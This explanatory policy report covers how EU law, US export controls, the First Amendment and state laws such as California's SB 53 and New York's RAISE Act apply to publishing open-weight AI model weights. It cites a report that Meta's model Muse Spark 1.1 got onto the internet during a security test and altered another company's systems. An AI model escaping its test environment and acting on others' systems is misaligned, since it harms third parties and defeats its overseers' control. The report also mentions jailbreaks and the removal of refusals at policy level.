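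CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expected to intensify them after August 2026, and would use its formal powers when these discussions fall short. This order is reasonable for closed models, because the company can still change the model after the talks, but talks about an open-weight model are useful only if they finish before publication.

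If the Commission demanded a recall of GLM-5.3, Z.ai could delete the model from its official pages, stop serving it to European customers and ask other sites to remove their copies. But copies already downloaded would remain, and Article 93 gives the Commission power over providers, not over the people who hold those copies. An order limited to the EU market would also leave the model available elsewhere, including to someone who wanted to attack a European company from abroad. The order could still keep the model out of European companies' products.

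Under the Act, a Chinese or American company that places a model on the EU market has the same duties as a European one, and must have an EU representative if the model has systemic risk. But the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. Its practical leverage is the company's wish to sell there, so it has little leverage over a developer that earns nothing from European users of its free weights.

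If a developer clearly excludes the EU market from a model's distribution and use, and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the provider. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for instance, gives no rights to people and companies based in the EU. Such a clause moves legal responsibility to a business that the Commission may find easier to reach, but it doesn't stop anyone in the EU from downloading the model.

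Developers who released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta has this later deadline for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024 and trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission does not require developers to retrain these older models if retraining is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

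### Biological models and private users

Specialised biological models, even dangerous ones, largely fall outside Chapter V. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, more than 20 times the general-purpose threshold. But it generates DNA sequences rather than language, and all its tasks are in biology. The Commission's examples exclude a model of weather or physical systems for similar reasons. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk of general-purpose models, so the Commission could not simply designate Evo 2 as a systemic-risk model.

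The limit makes sense for a law about models that thousands of companies build into products. A narrow tool has fewer uses, and scientists who share one may have no commercial purpose or compliance staff. The limit makes less sense as a way to prevent biological attacks, since a biological model can be dangerous because it is very good at one thing.

Chapter V places no duties on people who use a model, so someone who runs an uncensored model at home does not breach it, whatever they ask the model. Other parts of the Act cover organisations that use AI systems at work, but exempt individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law applies if a user attacks a network, and separate EU rules govern product liability and the export of dual-use goods.

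The EU has gone further for sexual imagery. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if producing such material is the system's purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council name data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and say that corrective measures should take account of open-source release. The ban also covers anyone using a system in a professional capacity who gets around its safeguards to create such material.

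No equivalent ban covers systems that write exploits or help with weapons. One likely reason is that the prohibited images are almost always unlawful, while a working exploit may be used in a crime or in a routine security test. A ban modelled on the new one would have to specify which requests a model must refuse, even though attackers and defenders often make the same requests.

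## Do US and allied export controls apply to published weights?

Export controls restrict who may send sensitive goods, software and know-how abroad. US law exempts most software from these controls once it is public, and the main international regimes have similar exemptions, even though publishing a model makes it available in almost every country at once. The US government imposed export controls on AI models in January 2025 and again in June 2026, but neither measure covered published weights.

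### Lists, licences and foreign nationals

Three US departments share responsibility for export controls and sanctions, as Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025). The State Department controls weapons exports, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. AI models mostly fall under Commerce's authority, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations.

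BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, and an exporter may need a licence for a listed item depending on what it is and where it is going. Unlisted American items usually don't need a licence, except for certain buyers or uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. Those buyers include companies on BIS's Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a security risk.

Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, give the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office. They warn that the rule can hinder safety testing, because many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. A licence can take a month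 or more, while AI companies try to finish their tests in weeks.

Weights probably count as technology under these rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reasons that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, because weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. An American developer's unpublished weights are therefore subject to the regulations, even though no entry on the list currently names them. For example, the developer would need a licence to send them to Z.ai, which is on the Entity List.

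### How uploading ends control

Publishing the weights can take them outside the regulations. The exclusion in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* covers unclassified technology or software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting the weights on a public website is enough. The general rule does not require the developer to notify anyone, test the software or keep it online for a minimum time.

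Uploading most software for anyone to download removes it from export control, so an exporter who needs a licence to send a file to one foreign laboratory can avoid the requirement by giving the file to everyone. People raised this problem when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last rewrote its definition of "published". One called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the file might not stay up for long, and another warned of intentional abuse. BIS nevertheless confirmed in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that published software is outside the rules.

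The exclusion is sensible for material that foreigners can already download, because requiring a licence to export it would burden researchers and achieve nothing. But the exclusion also covers the first upload, when the capability may be new to everyone outside the company.

Its wording is awkward for cautious developers, because an American company that shares a dangerous model only with vetted foreign researchers stays under export control, while one that gives the same model to everybody does not. A developer that checks who is asking and turns some people away has not made the weights available to the public. Ordinary licence terms, by contrast, should not prevent weights from being "published", because BIS says that copyright protections do not count as restrictions on dissemination.

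Someone who removes a published model's refusals and uploads the result can also rely on the exclusion, because the altered copy is public too. If they sell it privately to a few customers, the exclusion doesn't cover their changes. Even then, they would need a licence only for a prohibited buyer or use, since weights are not on the control list.

The definition does not address stolen material. When a commenter noted that someone other than the rightful owner might post the information, BIS agreed and said that other laws cover such cases. Those laws may punish a thief who leaks a closed model, but they cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

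### The Diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It would have required a licence to export them to any country, with exceptions for trusted recipients. *The Open-Weight Paradox* gives the threshold as 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

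According to the National Law Review, the rule also covered some closed weights produced abroad with advanced computing equipment subject to US controls. It did not require a licence for open-weight models, an approach BIS described as "consistent with its general practice". It also placed no new limits on using a closed model through an app or API.

BIS justified the control partly by arguing that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. Anyone can do the same with published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore argues that the exemption undermined the rest of the policy, since a developer could give a rival country for free the weights it would need a licence to sell there.

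The exemption was easier to defend in January 2025 than that argument suggests. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, requires officials to weigh three factors before controlling an emerging technology: its development abroad, the control's effect on its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The first and third factors weigh against a US-only control on published weights, because DeepSeek and other foreign developers can publish strong models of their own. Cremean concludes for similar reasons that controls on AI software would have limited effect.

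Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* also objects that such controls do little about misuse inside the United States, because no export occurs when an American criminal downloads an American model. The essay instead favours assessing each model's risk and limiting the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers of any nationality.

BIS also applied marginal-risk reasoning to closed models. A developer had to compare its closed model with published ones to decide whether the control applied, so each stronger open-weight release could have exempted some closed models. The rule had little practical effect because the Trump administration announced its rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. No equivalent entry has replaced 4E091.

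### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

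The law firm Steptoe reports that the order rested on a jailbreak. Someone had got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how a flaw could be abused. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. (The Diffusion rule had named models but was withdrawn before companies had to comply.)

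Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review identifies two legal bases for the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The regulation is a poor match for an order against every foreign national, and Commerce did not say in the letter what military-intelligence use it meant to prevent.

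Using a hosted model is also probably not an export. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, but someone who queries Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. Its rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

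Commerce could reply that a foreign company can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review article finds this unconvincing because the rules tolerate a similar risk, that someone will reconstruct source code from object code. The article also suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the published exclusion. That seems doubtful, because the public could use the models but could not obtain the software.

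A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June. A week later, in a notice Willison quotes, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. By then Anthropic had added a new safety filter to Fable 5, and Commerce's AI laboratory had tested it. The directive therefore led to a change in safeguards by putting pressure on a company that still controlled its model.

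Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the letter, and its weights were available to download within days under the MIT licence. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai trained the model on Huawei chips, apparently with no Nvidia hardware. If so, even a rule based on the use of American chips would have had little basis for covering it. Z.ai's place on the Entity List did not stop users from downloading the model, because the list limits what Americans may supply to Z.ai, not what they may download from it.

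In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to add more Chinese technology companies to the list, while Beijing was weighing export limits of its own. A listing can make it harder for a company to buy American chips for its next model, but it does not affect weights the company has already published.

### Did the directive withhold anything?

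R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. SecureWorld's *Alert* implies the latter by saying in its headline that GLM-5.2 had "matched Mythos on bug-finding". But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and GLM-5.2 was well behind even the earlier Mythos Preview in CAISI's test of exploit development. Downloadable models therefore did not make it pointless to restrict Anthropic's models, which could still do things that no downloadable model could.

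The advantage did not last long, though, as Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on two simulated networks by December. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) concludes that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed where innovation spreads through open-weight releases. Defenders can use that time, but a ban that also covers foreign defenders wastes some of it.

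Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying access can also backfire by sending customers to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This shows that users had alternatives, but it is weak evidence about the June directive, since most of the growth came before it and low prices are an obvious alternative explanation.

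In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, sees no good answer to how strict export controls should be. He warns that overly strict controls cost American companies sales and encourage foreign alternatives, as they did with satellites and encryption, while loose controls let adversaries obtain the technology. Publishing weights rules out a compromise, because a developer cannot publish them only to allies.

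### The exemption in Europe and the multilateral regimes

Allied countries coordinate their control lists through informal groups. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. Each member then writes the agreed controls into its own law, but China belongs to neither group.

Wassenaar exempts technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further distribution. BIS said in 2016 that its definition of "published" was substantially the same as those used by Wassenaar and the Australia Group. The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) has the same exemption in the notes to its control list, and copyright restrictions do not take software out of the public domain there either.

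EU law is less clear on whether the upload itself needs a licence. Under the EU regulation, exporting includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. One could therefore argue that the exemption covers only material that is already public, and that the first person to post a controlled item needs a licence. BIS rejected the equivalent reading of US rules in 2016.

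In 2012, the Dutch government used export controls to make the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for a licence before publishing research on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between ferrets. Fouchier received the licence, and his university medical centre challenged the requirement. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether publication needed a licence.

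If the Dutch government's reading is right, an EU country could require a licence before a European developer publishes a listed model. But neither the EU list nor the Wassenaar list had a general counterpart to the 2025 American entry for weights. The nearest entries cover software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections to extract data or change how a program runs. A general-purpose model that can write exploits is hardly "specially designed" for that. A model fine-tuned solely to produce such attacks might be covered, but only until it enters the public domain.

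### Controls that outlast publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The distinction is useful because the exclusion for published material exempts the weights from the controls, but not everything people do with them.

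Some American controls apply to people's conduct. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that US persons need authorisation to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world. An American who fine-tuned a public model for a foreign weapons laboratory would violate this rule, even though the laboratory could have downloaded the original model. The EU regulation also has rules on technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction.

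The American rule depends on what the person sharing a model knows, so it applies much more clearly to deliberate help for a weapons programme than to a public upload. Someone who publishes an uncensored model knows that a stranger might misuse it, but probably not that any particular weapons programme will benefit. Researchers who test whether a model can help with biological weapons also fear violating the rule, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, who ask BIS to confirm that good-faith testing is lawful.

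Export controls can cover a model's outputs even if they do not cover its weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of models from four leading American developers. In response to ordinary questions, without jailbreaks, every model gave information that an expert judged likely to fall under State Department weapons controls in at least one category. Nobody built the items to check the answers, so the tests show a legal problem but not how useful the information was.

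The published exclusion might not cover such answers, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something no one has published, and it gives each answer to one person, not to the public. The essay argues that the company running a closed model is the exporter of its answers, and that a user's jailbreak does not automatically relieve the company of civil liability.

The essay does not cover open-weight models, but its reasoning also applies to an American company that runs one for foreign customers. Like Anthropic, that company decides who gets access and which filters apply. A foreign user who runs a downloaded copy at home receives nothing from the United States, so there is no exporter to hold responsible. Chip controls and proposed obligations for cloud providers also target companies that can still refuse a customer.

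### Is publishing weights protected speech?

BIS wrote the exclusion for published material and could narrow it without legislation from Congress. According to the Harvard Law Review, the sanctions law has a statutory exemption for "informational materials" that the export regulations lack. But a stricter rule for weights would face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds.

The leading cases concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but export rules required permission first. Bernstein sued and won in a federal district court. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that Snuffle's source code was protected as speech, because cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly did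 not decide whether object code was protected.

The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended without a new ruling, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because it is a way to exchange ideas about programming. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules. Courts can still restrict the publication of code that counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

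Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are much less like speech than source code is. A programmer can read source code and understand the idea in it, but even an expert learns little from the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights without running the model or using sophisticated analysis. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can carry out instructions. On this view, weights resemble object code, which courts have generally declined to treat as speech.

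An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity, and so have a clear claim to be treated as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to restrictions on them. This claim is weakest for weights that someone distributes to automate hacking and more plausible for a general chatbot that people use to write and learn.

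Rozenshtein's comparison with object code seems the stronger argument for a narrow rule on dangerous models, but it does not settle every case. Some researchers study weights to find out what a model has learned, and Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion suggests what a court might look for, since the panel objected to officials' nearly unlimited discretion and the lack of adequate procedural safeguards.

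### Gun files and encryption code

Digital files for printing guns are in some ways a closer comparison, because they too are instructions for a machine. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take such files offline because posting them might be an unauthorised export of weapons data. Unlike BIS, it treated the upload itself as needing permission. The company sued on free-speech grounds, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to block the government while the case continued. The majority found that the possible harm to national security outweighed the company's interest for the time being, and it did not decide whether the files were speech.

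The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but a federal court in Seattle blocked that change on administrative-law grounds. In 2020 the government moved control of many such files to Commerce, which wrote an exception to its exclusion for published material. Several states objected that the new rules were too weak. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision on those grounds. None of these rulings decided whether a government may restrict files because of what a machine can do with them.

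Commerce's exception for gun files is still in force. A file that a machine can use directly to make a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), remains controlled even after someone posts it online. Encryption software has a separate exception, which dates back to the disputes of the 1990s, but the current rules require very little of most developers.

| Material posted online | Position under the Export Administration Regulations |
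|---|---|
| AI model weights | Outside the rules, with no notice required |
| Encryption source code that uses standard methods | Outside the rules, with no notice required |
| Encryption source code that uses non-standard methods | Outside the rules once the developer has notified BIS and the National Security Agency |
| Files ready for a machine to make a gun, frame or receiver | Still controlled |

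These exceptions suggest two ways to treat weights with weaponisable capabilities. One is a rule like the one for guns, which would require an American developer to get a licence before uploading such a model. That could stop a first release, but it would raise the free-speech question most directly, and officials would have to define which models are dangerous. This would be harder than recognising a file for a gun frame, because the same model may write exploits for both attackers and defenders.

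The encryption rule requires much less. The developer emails the two agencies the code's URL or a copy of the code, and does not have to wait for approval. A similar rule for weights could require the URL, the results of any tests for weaponisable capabilities and a contact person. It would burden speech far less than a licence does, and would help the government examine a model early and warn the owners of vulnerable software.

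A notification requirement would not stop people from removing a model's refusals, and it would delay the model's release only if it included a waiting period. It would also mostly bind American developers, while the open-weight models that are best at hacking come from China.

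## What do US federal and state AI rules require before weights are published?

No federal AI rule in force in December 2026 requires a developer to test a model, notify an agency or wait before publishing its weights. California requires developers of very large models to publish safety documents when they release a model, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, but neither state requires developers to ask permission first.

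### A federal review for closed models

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) set up a voluntary safety review in June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered, because the threshold is based only on hacking ability.

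The order rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence or preclearance for publishing models. A developer who opts out faces no penalty, according to the law firm Fenwick in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

The White House completed the detailed framework in early August and showed it to selected companies, but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The capability threshold is classified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports, so outsiders cannot check which models qualify.

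*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes the framework's terms, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

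The text is secret, so the evidence for this exclusion comes from anonymous sources, but several accounts agree. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials also told companies the exemption might not last.

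A week later, a White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026) reports that an open model would have to match Anthropic's Mythos-class models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to be covered. Some officials feared that businesses would avoid cheaper open models if only closed ones could get government approval. They also recognised that a wait of up to 30 days could slow development. The White House does not appear to have announced the change since.

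Kimi K3.1 Pro has arguably met that condition, since it matched Mythos 5 on two simulated networks. But its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese, and the review depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Extending the framework would therefore mainly affect American developers.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Because the August terms exclude open-weight models, the government could review a closed release of Muse Spark 1.2 but not an open one, even though Meta could withdraw only the closed release.

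MacCarthy also calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other intervention. The government had already shown it could apply such pressure. In late June, it got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Officials could press an American company in the same way before it published weights, but once the weights were public, the company could no longer restrict access to them.

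### What CAISI can do

CAISI cannot stop a model's release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and doesn't regulate companies. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with major developers, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer, because it can download the weights like anyone else. When it does this, it usually reports after the release. CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after Z.ai released the model for download on 16 June. Even when CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before the weights were due out, they had no legal power to delay publication.

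CAISI's reports can still help defenders prepare for a model's abilities and help companies decide whether to use it. They also give Congress evidence from outside the industry. A law that made release depend on test results could build on this work, but it would have to give some agency the power to block a release.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Unlike the federal framework, it covers both open and closed models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", which covers publishing weights.

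The law applies to developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the law's threshold, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B just over a third, so an efficiently designed model could be very good at hacking and still be exempt.

By the time they release a model, all developers above the compute threshold must publish a short report on it, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

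Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, have further duties. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and review the safeguards before deciding to release a model. With each new model, they must summarise the risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside testers.

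That last duty gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. For example, California's attorney general could now sue Meta if it published a model that its 2025 framework required it to withhold. But Meta could first weaken the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. At $2 an hour for an H100 processor, 10^26 FLOP of training costs roughly $140 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 1% of that. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit may deter a large company more than the fine.

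### Which attacks count

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

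SB 53's condition on human oversight excludes much of the danger from open-weight models. A criminal who chooses the targets and steps in when the model gets stuck is arguably overseeing it, so the law might not cover their attack, however much damage it did. An attack on one hospital would probably fall below the damage threshold anyway. A developer could therefore comply with the law without assessing the kinds of cyberattack its model is most likely to make easier.

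For biological and chemical weapons, the law has a stricter rule on public information. A developer can disregard information already public in a similar form only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". The developer therefore cannot dismiss a dangerous answer just because a rival's published model already gives it. This prevents a series of releases in which each developer justifies its own by citing the previous one.

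The law doesn't specifically require developers to test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, but it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that a developer misled the public by presenting refusal training as adequate protection for published weights. The developer could argue in its defence that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which the law allows.

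Oddly, what a developer must report under the incident rules can depend on the model's licence. Reportable incidents include "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Apache 2.0 authorises people to remove refusals, so doing so would not count. It might count under Meta's older Llama terms, which ban the removal of safety measures. A developer that lets everyone modify its model may therefore have less to report, unless the harm is large enough to count as catastrophic.

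### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

As passed in June 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act could have stopped a release, because it prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53.

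New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

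The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and raised the possibility of withholding federal funds, as 高 describes. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override them by statute, but the proposal had not become law by June, according to an expert quoted by CPO Magazine. Congress does not appear to have passed it since. SB 53 still applies because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but by its own terms SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

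高 reports that OpenAI wants a single national standard to replace the state laws, whereas Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong. A pre-emptive federal law that copied the White House framework's definition would remove open-weight developers' state duties without replacing them.

### Modified copies and the vetoed SB 1047

In 2024, California nearly enacted a much stricter law, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

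The dispute over open-weight models was mainly about copies modified by other people. The developer's duty of care would have covered "derivatives", including modified copies. Someone who modified a model would have become responsible as a developer only after using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against their removal.

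Opponents, including Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that developers would stop publishing weights because they could not control what others did with their models. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, and that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The supporters had a point, since a developer can test what a model does without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But the opponents' concern was also reasonable, because the bill, like the EU's Code, might have required the developer of a model that is good at hacking to keep the weights private.

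Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by size and cost when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. SB 53 nevertheless kept the compute threshold. It dropped the duty of care and the ban on risky releases, and it has no rule on derivatives.

### A large developer, a start-up, a foreign company and a modifier

| Who publishes the weights | Duties under SB 53 | Maximum fine per violation |
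|---|---|---|
| Large US developer, above both thresholds | Safety framework, risk summaries, release report, incident reports | $1 million |
| US start-up above the compute threshold only | Release report, incident reports | None |
| Any developer below the compute threshold | None | None |
| Chinese developer | Depend on compute and revenue, as for a US company | $1 million if large, but hard to collect |
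| US modifier who removes the refusals | Normally none | None |

Few small developers could afford to reach the compute threshold. A well-funded start-up might, but the fines apply only to large developers. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, though it also stated in SB 53 that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January each year whether to update the definitions.

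SB 53 also covers foreign companies. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would have the full set of duties for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But the attorney general would have to show that a California court has authority over the company and then enforce the judgment. That would be harder still against a developer with no office or customers in the state, even if thousands of Californians had downloaded its weights.

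California's SB 53 defines a developer by the computing power that "the person has used", so on a natural reading, someone who removes a published model's refusals would count as a developer only if they used 10^26 FLOP themselves. Even if a court added in the original developer's training compute, the modifier could be fined only if they also had more than $500 million in revenue. California's law therefore does less about altered copies than the EU's, which at least sets a threshold at which a modifier takes on duties.

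### Chinese origin and dangerous abilities

Federal concern about Chinese models combines two problems that need different remedies. Americans may come to depend on software from companies under Beijing's influence, and anyone anywhere can use a capable model to carry out attacks. Whether a measure would also apply to an American model with the same abilities shows which problem it addresses.

Many measures so far fail that test. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* encouraged open-weight AI in general, but directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Axios reports that the administration also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That would have put pressure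 on identifiable hosts, but an attacker could have used a host abroad.

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. They compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove, but warn that models are harder to trace because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

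Four of the report's five findings are about the models' Chinese origin: widespread use that is hard to track, low prices, the copying of American models and a Chinese state strategy to create dependence. The fifth is about both capability and origin, covering the models' growing abilities and the possibility that they behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. An American model could have the same hacking ability, but a hidden tendency to serve Beijing would be specific to Chinese models.

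The committees' main evidence of dangerous ability is GLM-5.3. They say someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

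The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A procurement ban could protect an agency from a model with hidden flaws, but it would not have protected the South Korean banks, whose attacker did not need an American company's permission to use a DeepSeek model. The report also recommends sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, which would help against models from any country.

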